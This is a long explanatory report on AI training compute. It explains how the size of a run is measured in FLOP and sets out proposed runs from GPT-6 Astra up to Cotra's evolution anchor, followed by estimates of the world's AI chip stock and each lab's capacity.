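# Whether existing computing power could train the largest proposed AI models, and whether a government could claim it for military use

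## How the computing power behind an AI model is counted

Companies build modern AI models by running very large calculations on AI chips, which are specialised processors that do huge numbers of simple sums at the same time. Larger calculations tend to produce more capable models, so developers keep increasing their size. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that the calculations used to build leading language models have grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Some proposals now call for calculations at least a hundred times larger than today's largest.

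Could the AI chips that exist in late 2026 carry out a calculation of that size? Could a government, lawfully and in practice, give military work priority on those chips, and what would everyone else lose if it did? The two questions are connected because a calculation that needs a large share of the world's chips can happen only if someone can pool them. A fairly small number of rival companies, and the firms that rent from them, now hold the chips. A government with legal power over private capacity, such as the United States may have under the Defense Production Act of 1950, is one of the few bodies that could force them to pool their chips. It could also use that power to break up a pool by taking chips for military work.

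### Training, experiments and inference

A model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters, which start out random. During training, the chips take in a batch of text, split into word fragments called tokens, and compute the model's prediction of each next token in a step called the forward pass. A backward pass then calculates how much each parameter contributed to the errors, and the software adjusts every parameter slightly. This cycle repeats until the model has processed trillions of tokens. Each adjustment builds on the one before, so the chips must keep exchanging results, and one slow link can delay them all.

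A training run is the continuous computation that produces one model in this way. The same chips are also used for experiments and inference. Researchers run experiments before a training run to test ideas. Many of these are small trial runs whose models nobody releases, which Epoch AI also calls by their industry name, "derisking runs". Inference happens after the training run and means running the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. It needs only forward passes, and one user's answer does not depend on another's, so a company can spread it over many separate groups of chips.

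The final training run accounts for a small share of what a developer spends on research computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that share for three developers. At OpenAI in 2024, the runs behind released models took 9.6% of the research computing budget, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. At Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed the spending in stock-market filings, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Three companies are a small sample, but the pattern holds across very different sizes and two countries.

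Inference also uses a large share of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its 2025 computing power roughly evenly between research and inference. If final training runs still took a tenth of the research half, they used only about a twentieth of the company's total. A developer could therefore attempt a far larger run than usual by diverting computing power from experiments and from serving customers.

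Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could do 23 training runs a month of the size that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. That is around 70 runs in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. Microsoft or its tenant can use that capacity either for 70 experiments of GPT-4's size or for one run about 70 times as large.

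### FLOP, FLOP/s and the size of a run

The unit of computation is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. It is easily confused with FLOP/s, or operations per second, which measures the speed of a chip or a data centre. The difference is like that between kilometres and kilometres per hour. Chip makers usually quote speeds in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second.

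The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. The European Commission (2025), which needs such totals to apply the EU's AI Act, gives the usual formula in its guidelines for developers:

**run size = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds**

Peak speed is what a chip can do on paper, and utilisation is the share of that speed a real run achieves. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days at 40% utilisation. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and 100 days last 8.64 million seconds:

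10,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That run is more than three times the 10²⁵ FLOP above which EU law presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones and attaches extra duties to it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some fifteen times as much as the developer's run. To match it in the same 100 days, on the same assumptions, the developer would need about 146,000 H100s.

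There is a second way to reach the total, which starts from the model instead of the hardware. In a forward pass each parameter costs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass costs about twice as much again. That makes six in all:

**run size ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The European Commission gives the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. By the same rule, the 10,000 H100s above could train a model with 400 billion parameters on about 14 trillion tokens. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the calculation includes only those.

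In *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, Epoch AI prefers this second method when a developer has published enough detail, because the hardware method usually involves guessing utilisation. Often developers don't publish the details. Even the estimates Epoch AI calls "confident" have a 90% range of a factor of three either way, and for "speculative" ones, such as GPT-4's, the factor is about 31. "A hundred times today's largest run" is therefore an imprecise target.

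Two correct counts of the computing power used to train the same model can differ, partly because they may include different stages of the work. For the most capable models, the European Commission counts pre-training (the long first pass over text), later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, which is text that another model writes for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. The Commission excludes failed experiments, exploratory research and safety evaluations. Epoch AI records fine-tuning in a separate column.

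### Utilisation and precision

Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%, so 40% is in the middle of the range. That assumption suits pre-training better than reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model produces many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Producing attempts is inference, which keeps the arithmetic units less busy. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilisation for that stage in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, which suggests that outsiders don't know the figure well. A run with a lot of reinforcement learning would do much less computation than the 40% assumption implies.

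The count also depends on precision, which is set by how many binary digits, or bits, a chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, halving the bits doubles the speed, as a rule of thumb. On an H100, for example, moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic raises peak speed from 989 to 1,979 TFLOP/s. Developers have already moved from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, which leaves little room for further gains from lower precision.

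NVIDIA's own table lists speeds twice as high as those figures, at 1,979 TFLOP/s for 16-bit work and 3,958 for 8-bit, each with an asterisk. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page notes that the asterisk means "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips part of the arithmetic because certain numbers are zero. Ordinary ("dense") training gets half the listed speed. The figure 1,979 can therefore mean either the 16-bit speed with sparsity or the 8-bit speed without it, and mixing them up causes an error of a factor of two.

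For 10,000 H100s over 100 days, the assumptions work out as follows:

| Utilisation | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 30% | 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 40% | 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 50% | 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Lower-precision arithmetic lets chips perform more operations per second but does not change the number of operations needed to train a model. The European Commission and Epoch AI both count every operation equally, whatever its number of bits, so a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is the same size in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. On the same chips, the 8-bit run would take about half as long if utilisation stayed the same, but utilisation may fall because the links between chips would be no faster.

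### The H100-equivalent

AI chips come in dozens of types, so analysts usually add up their computing power in a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides each chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by that of an H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Amazon's Trainium2 reaches 1,299 TFLOP/s and the H100 reaches 1,979, so a Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s. On paper, the training run worked out above would need 10,000 H100s, about 15,200 Trainium2s or just under 4,000 GB200s.

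A million H100 equivalents (H100e) running for 100 days at 40% utilisation would perform 6.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, or about half that in 16-bit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip designers had sold a total of roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025.

The H100e measures only arithmetic speed, but a chip also needs memory and connections to other chips. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes and exchanges up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. Holding the model alone takes 13 H100s, not counting the extra data that training requires, and those chips have to pass intermediate results back and forth.

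The H800, a variant of the H100 for the Chinese market, counts as one H100e because it has the same peak speed, but its memory and links are worse. Denain and Wu therefore assume 15–35% utilisation when pre-training on H800s. At 25%, the middle of that range, 10,000 H800s would deliver 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days of 16-bit work, compared with 3.4 × 10²⁵ for 10,000 H100s at 40%.

Memory and the links between chips matter even more in inference than in training. Jason Li of Epoch AI has built an index that accounts for both. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that, by this index, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year. Capacity measured only in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. The H100e is therefore a fair first measure of capacity for training, but it is a poor measure of how much work finished models can do.

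The count also omits differences in software and layout. Code tuned for Nvidia's chips does not run unmodified on Google's or Amazon's, so a total in H100e may combine chips that no existing program could use together. Even with identical chips, output can depend on how they are arranged. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of an Nvidia system in which one group of chips handles the memory-heavy phase of inference and another handles the arithmetic-heavy phase, which raises useful output considerably without changing the peak FLOP/s.

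### From chip to cloud

Manufacturers mount H100s in servers, usually eight at a time, and data-centre operators stack the servers in racks along with network switches and power equipment. In Nvidia's newer NVL72 design, which Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* uses for its estimates, one rack closely connects 72 chips. A data centre links many racks and supplies the electricity and cooling. The 10,000 H100s in the worked example would fill 1,250 servers and, by Epoch AI's rule for power draw, need about 14 megawatts. OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest, will cost $32 billion and have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

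Few AI developers own the machines they use. They rent most of their computing power through the cloud from companies that own data centres, often on contracts of several years. Epoch AI's central estimates are that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle owned nearly all of this capacity. Google also trains its own models on part of its stock and, according to Epoch AI, devotes about half of its AI computing power to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's own models.

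Control over the work that chips do can also be separate from ownership of the chips. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's own chips for its cloud customers, and Epoch AI estimates that this capacity may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI probably could not switch those chips to a training run. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e, from its competitor xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. A government that wanted Colossus 1 would have to deal with SpaceX over the building and the chips, and with Anthropic over the work running on them.

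## The largest training runs that have been proposed

A "proposed" training run can be one that a company is putting up buildings for, a forecast that extends a trend in computing power, or a theoretical requirement, which is an estimate of how much computation some level of ability would take, whether or not anyone can supply it. These differ enormously in size. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by early 2028 could do a run of a little over 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, while the best-known theoretical requirement reaches 10⁴¹ FLOP.

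### Today's largest run

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably took more computation to train than Grok 4, which took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) gives nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for Astra, over 50 million times what OpenAI's first GPT model took in 2018. The figure comes from a New York Times graphic that uses Epoch AI's estimates.

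OpenAI's disclosures about the hardware fit that figure. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company called this its largest training run ever and said it used more than 100,000 GPUs (AI chips of the type Nvidia makes) at its Stargate site in Texas. They were Grace Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB200, so 100,000 of them count as about 253,000 H100e. At 40% utilisation they would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 58 days of 8-bit arithmetic or 116 days of 16-bit, both normal lengths for a run. But the hardware only roughly constrains the total, since 100 days of 8-bit arithmetic on the same chips would come to 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

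Rival developers could have trained models of about the same size. With 300 megawatts set aside for a single run at the end of 2025, a developer could have powered roughly 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Either fleet would perform 1.2 to 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 to 100 days of 8-bit work. That much power was about a sixth of the capacity Anthropic was using then, and a smaller share of OpenAI's. A slightly larger run than Astra's may well exist, but this estimate is based on the capacity companies had, not on evidence about any particular model.

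When a developer discloses neither its hardware nor the size of its model, Epoch AI estimates the size of the training run from the model's test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose run size is known. When Epoch AI tested this method by leaving out known models one at a time, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-v2 was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the extra computation used in answering may change how scores relate to training. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so hardware is the main clue to the size of their training runs.

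A reasonable round estimate for today's frontier is therefore 10²⁷ FLOP. If the factor of three that Epoch AI attaches to its "confident" estimates applies here too, the true figure could be between 3 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁷. A run a hundred times larger would then take 10²⁹ FLOP, or half that if the baseline is still Grok 4.

### How fast runs have grown

Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% range: four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Developers achieved this by using more chips, better chips and longer runs, and their training costs rose about 3.5-fold a year.

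Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a model that takes a year to train is built with methods that are a year old when it is finished. Growth could slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

The largest runs already seem to be growing more slowly than the trend, which Epoch AI fits to the top five models, not just the largest. Grok 3 was the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, and reached 4.6 × 10²⁶ in February 2025. Astra, 19 months later, is about twice that size, whereas fivefold growth a year would have made it thirteen times as large. OpenAI's largest run has grown about threefold a year since GPT-4, which used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023.

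GPT-5, released in 2025, used less pre-training than GPT-4.5, partly because OpenAI needed the chips elsewhere. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more. Such a run would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning was delivering similar gains for a small fraction of the cost.

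Epoch AI expected this to be temporary and correctly predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more computing power than GPT-4.5. You's forecast did not include a new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. Astra came close to that size a few months before then, although its total may include reinforcement learning, which You's figure left out.

### Runs that companies are building for

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies have to start now on most of the sites they will use in 2028. The capacity of those sites limits the size of the training runs they could host. The sizes below assume that one run uses the whole site for 100 days, at 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic.

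OpenAI's next expansion is fairly modest. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said another 400,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs were on the way (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*). They would add about a million H100e, enough for a training run of 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceX's AI business. It has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips and could do about 10²⁸ FLOP, ten times Astra. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which would allow 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 training runs of GPT-4's size a month by the end of 2027, or about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days.

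Companies rarely give a whole site to one run, and none of these figures is an announced plan for a model. Still, one company could carry out a run of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP without a technical leap or a new kind of institution. It would have to finish a building it has already planned, then use the whole building for the run for three months and give up whatever else it could earn from it in that time.

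### Forecasts for 2028 to 2031

The most detailed forecast is Epoch AI's from 2024. Its researchers examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, and concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by then. They mostly left open whether any developer would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

Their starting point was Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s, with 27 megawatts of installed power. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ is 5,000 times larger, but they did not expect it to need 5,000 times the power:

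- chips would do four times as much work per watt
- the move from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double that
- runs would last three times as long

Together that is a saving of 24-fold, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

The last of those assumptions implies a run of 216 days, three times the 72 days that Llama's run took. In 100 days, the period used for the sites above, the same chips would complete less than half of that run.

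Epoch AI then worked out how large a run each scarce input would allow. Power was the tightest:

| Input available by 2030 | Amount | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a US network of data centres | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| AI chips for training | 20–400 million H100e | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |

The supply of training data and the delays in moving results between chips set looser limits.

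The forecast has been fairly accurate so far. Fourfold growth a year from Llama's size in July 2024 would give about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2026, and Astra is slightly above that. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, the largest run now has to grow about 3.4-fold a year, which is slower than the long-run trend but a little faster than OpenAI's runs have grown since GPT-4. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run would reach that size around the start of 2030, and at threefold growth, in the middle of 2031.

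A training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is also the size that the name "GPT-6" would once have implied. Each earlier GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and GPT-6 would be two such steps from GPT-4. Astra is about 50 times the size of GPT-4, which is less than one generation by that standard.

A more cautious projection starts from the electricity that one company might control. Suppose a leading developer has 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and can spare three for a pre-training run in 2028. A gigawatt can power enough Nvidia Blackwell chips to provide about a million H100e, so a three-month run would use about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Suppose the same developer has 40 gigawatts at the end of 2030 and uses 11 for its next run, with chips two generations newer that provide about 3.2 million H100e per gigawatt. That run, in 2031, would use 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

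This path keeps up with the fivefold trend until 2028, then slows to little more than doubling each year. The 2028 figure is fairly solid because it depends on existing chips and is close to what Hyperion could do. The 2031 figure depends on guesses about a company's future size, the share it can spare, and processors not yet on sale.

In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner went further, expecting the largest training cluster to grow tenfold every two years. It would have about 1 million H100e and use 1 gigawatt around 2026, 10 million H100e and 10 gigawatts around 2028, and 100 million H100e and 100 gigawatts around 2030. The 2030 cluster would cost more than a trillion dollars and use over a fifth of the electricity the United States now produces.

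In 100 days, the three clusters could do training runs of about 7 × 10²⁷, 7 × 10²⁸ and 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for 100 million H100e is similar, at 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Colossus 2 has already passed the size Aschenbrenner gave for 2026. The 2028 size looks harder to reach, because Hyperion will begin that year with a little over a third of the ten million H100e. No single company has shown that it could pay for the trillion-dollar cluster, which is one reason why people who take it seriously tend to give the state a role. Epoch AI estimates that a US national project, a state-led effort that pools private chips, could do a smaller run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

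### Theoretical requirements

In the 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra based the estimates on comparisons with biology, which Cotra called anchors.

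The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs before adulthood. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a person needs about 10⁹ seconds (some 32 years) to become a capable adult, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. The evolution anchor is the computation performed by all the nervous systems that existed before humans appeared. Cotra estimated that together they performed about 10²⁵ FLOP/s for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds (hundreds of millions of years), which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

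Cotra gave most of the weight to anchors between these two, which start from the size of neural network that might match a brain. The evolution anchor got only 10%. It comes closest to an upper limit because it counts the whole blind search that produced intelligence, most of which engineers can skip. All the anchors assume the training methods of 2020, and Cotra expected better methods to reduce the computing power required over time.

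Today's frontier training runs already use a thousand times as much compute as the bare lifetime figure. Whether that figure is too low depends on what you think current models can do. According to Axios, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had Astra in mind when he told reporters that, in his personal view, the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). If he is right, AGI took about 10²⁷ FLOP with the methods of 2026, and the higher anchors are no longer a good guide to how much compute is needed. But Cotra's bar is transforming the world economy, and a model could count as AGI for Brockman without clearing it.

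The evolution anchor is an extreme case rather than a planned training run. It requires 100 trillion times as much computation as today's largest runs. Training runs would take another twenty years to reach that size if they kept growing fivefold a year. The anchor matters here because a claim that existing chips are "enough for any training run" has to cover it.

### The sizes to test

Four sizes of training run cover the range. One very large site could do a run of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028. Epoch AI's forecast and the power-based projection for 2031 both reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster gives 10³⁰ FLOP after rounding up, and the theoretical case of 10⁴¹ FLOP comes from the evolution anchor. The multiples in the table are relative to today's frontier, taken as 10²⁷ FLOP.

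| Run | FLOP | Multiple of today's frontier | Author | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | just under 10²⁷ | 1 | Epoch AI, via Info Data | Already trained |
| All of Colossus 2 for 100 days | 10²⁸ | 10 | Calculated from Epoch AI's capacity figure | Company building |
| All of Hyperion for 100 days, 2028 | 2.5 × 10²⁸ | 25 | Calculated from Epoch AI's capacity figure | Company building |
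| 3 GW of Blackwell chips, 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 20 | Power-based calculation | Forecast |
| Largest feasible run by 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 200 | Epoch AI | Forecast |
| 11 GW of future chips, 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 220 | Power-based calculation | Forecast |
| Trillion-dollar cluster, 2030 | 7 × 10²⁹, rounded up to 10³⁰ | 700 to 1,000 | Calculated from Aschenbrenner's cluster size | Forecast |
| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 100 trillion | Cotra | Theoretical |

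## How much AI computing capacity exists, and who controls it

Whether existing chips could do a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP or more depends partly on which chips count as existing. The widest measure is the sold stock, which covers every AI chip delivered so far. The operational stock leaves out chips that nobody has installed yet. A developer that wants to keep a run in one place is limited by the largest single site, and a developer that can't get hold of anyone else's chips is limited by the capacity it already uses. These measures are far apart:

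| Measure | Capacity (H100e) | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sold stock | about 20 million | end of 2025 |
| Sold stock, extrapolated | about 50 million | early December 2026 |
| Operational stock | 12–16 million | end of 2025 |
| Operational stock, extrapolated | 31–39 million | early December 2026 |
| Largest site (Colossus 2) | 1.5 million | November 2026 |
| Largest user among developers (OpenAI) | 1.7 million | end of 2025 |

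### Chips sold

The total of 20 million H100e is almost a year old, but Epoch AI's growth rates allow a rough update. The five main chip designers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's graphic *Ranked*. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million of these and Google 976,000, while AMD, Amazon and Huawei together shipped 579,000. According to Epoch AI, the capacity sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is about 26% a quarter. If that rate held through 2026, designers had sold about 42 million H100e in total by the end of September and about 50 million by early December.

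Other evidence fits that total. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year. At that rate, 20 million would become 52 million in a year. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, close to the 1.9 million expected from the 2.5-fold trend. The match is partly luck, because Broadcom's shipments had doubled in one quarter as it moved to more powerful chips.

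Growth may also have slowed. Nvidia had booked no sales of Rubin, its newest generation of chips, by the end of July, and Epoch AI sees some sign of a slowdown, which could be a lull between generations or noise. The total at the end of 2026 would be 38 million H100e if sales had stayed flat at their late-2025 level, 53 million on the 2.5-fold trend, and 60 million if sales had grown 3.3-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated from data up to late 2025.

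On that trend, more than 60% of the computing power ever sold is less than a year old. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, but this hardly matters because so much of the stock is new.

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales from the company's reported revenue from computing products, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It uses Nvidia's statements to investors to split that revenue among chip models, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price to get the number of chips sold. For the third quarter of 2025, this gives about 541,000 B300 chips at $43,000 each. A B300 counts as 2.53 H100s, so those chips add 1.37 million H100 equivalents. If the true average price was 10% higher than estimated, Nvidia sold about 9% fewer chips. Nvidia has also disclosed some shipment totals, which limits the error in the estimate.

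The estimate for Amazon is much less certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* starts from two data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic, which held an estimated 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026. It assumes these were perhaps half of all Trainium2s in use, which would make the total about 2.6 million. But Amazon has disclosed a total of 1.4 million deployed by early 2026, a figure Epoch AI cites in its work on who uses the chips. The difference of 1.2 million chips is equivalent to about 0.8 million H100e, or 4% of the world total at the end of 2025, so even a large error here would not change the overall picture.

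Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and calls its own ranges for the company "relatively unprincipled". Across all designers, most of the 90% ranges for a given chip and quarter run from about two-thirds of the central figure to about 1.5 times that figure. The count also leaves out smaller designers and some chips, such as Meta's in-house MTIA, which Meta made in fairly low volumes in 2025.

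### Chips running

Installing a delivered chip takes time. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, said in May 2025 that about three months passed between delivery and first revenue. By late 2025 it had cut that to weeks. But Nvidia can book a sale before a cloud company receives the chips, for example when it sells to a server manufacturer first. Epoch AI therefore assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters after a sale, with one quarter as its central figure.

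Applied to the sold stock, a delay of one quarter means that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and a delay of two quarters means about 12 million. Here is the same calculation carried through 2026 on the 2.5-fold trend, in millions of H100e:

| Quarter | Sold in the quarter | Total sold by its end | Running, one-quarter delay | Running, two-quarter delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
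| Q4 2025 | 4.5 | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Q1 2026 | 5.7 | 26 | 20 | 16 |
| Q2 2026 | 7.1 | 33 | 26 | 20 |
| Q3 2026 | 9.0 | 42 | 33 | 26 |
| Q4 2026 | 11.3 | 53 | 42 | 33 |

In early December, 39 million H100e would be running with the shorter delay and 31 million with the longer one. Another 11 to 19 million would be sold but idle, about as much as the whole world was running a year earlier. A government could redirect those idle chips without interrupting anyone's work, but it would need buildings and electricity for them.

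Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted a little over 15 million H100 equivalents and calculated that the chips alone would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Servers, networks and cooling roughly double that.

### The largest site

SpaceX's Colossus 2, at 1.5 million H100e, holds about 3% of the capacity ever sold and 4 or 5% of what is running. Its lead is small. In its site-by-site data from mid-2026, Epoch AI expected three other sites to reach about a million H100e each by mid-November: Meta's Prometheus, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, and the data-centre company QTS's site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, was due to have about 820,000 and Microsoft's in Atlanta about 740,000. Together with Colossus 2, these sites would hold around 6 million H100e, roughly one-sixth of the capacity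 that is running.

The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000 H100e. The world's stock has grown slightly more slowly, so the largest site's share has slowly risen. At the end of 2025 the largest site was New Carlisle, with 470,000 H100e, or 3 or 4% of the capacity then running. The next large increase will probably come in late 2027, when Epoch AI expects Google's Goodnight site to reach 2 million H100e, up from about 250,000 in August 2026.

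Companies seldom publish the capacity of a site, so Epoch AI often works from satellite images. *Huawei Horinger*, its file on a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, tracks the site building by building. In June 2025 an image showed coloured smears on the first building's cooling fans, a sign that they were turning, so Epoch AI marked the building as running. By March 2026 another building had its cooling towers, but Epoch AI did not count it because no vapour rose from them and a crane still stood overhead. In May the fans were turning and cars were parked outside, so Epoch AI counted it. A third building followed in August.

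The images show cooling equipment but not the chips inside. Epoch AI estimates the power supply from the size of this equipment, works out which chips Huawei could have installed by then, and scales the result by a reported rack occupancy of about 76%. This gives an estimate of 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100e for Horinger. If the racks are only half full, the site has a third less computing power.

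In November Epoch AI put Horinger's capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's, but by its current figures the ratio is a little over 5%. A fourth building, which Epoch AI expects to open in late December, would bring Horinger to 104,000 H100e and the ratio to 7%. A larger Chinese site, Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei, had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026, which is still less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity.

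Part of Horinger's problem is efficiency. It gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt, while Nvidia's GB200s would supply about 1,200, based on power figures Epoch AI uses elsewhere. Huawei's chips would therefore need about two and a half times as much electricity to provide the same computing capacity.

### What one developer uses

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much computing capacity five leading laboratories were using at the end of 2025. The estimates include capacity used for research, training and inference, whether the laboratory rents the chips or its parent company owns them.

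| Laboratory | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI bases its estimate for OpenAI on the company's statement that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. It assumes that OpenAI was adding the same mix of chips that Nvidia had been selling about a quarter earlier. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts and a GB200 about 2,090, including each chip's share of the server and network. A gigawatt can therefore run roughly 690,000 H100s or 480,000 GB200s, and that many GB200s have the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s. The estimate depends a good deal on how many of the newer chips OpenAI had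 received by December.

The estimate from power also depends on whether OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts included cooling and other building loads. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that it did, in which case OpenAI had only a little over a million H100e. OpenAI's spending suggests that it did not. The company reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, which at the rental prices of the time would have paid for about 1.64 million H100e by the end of the year, close to the estimate from power.

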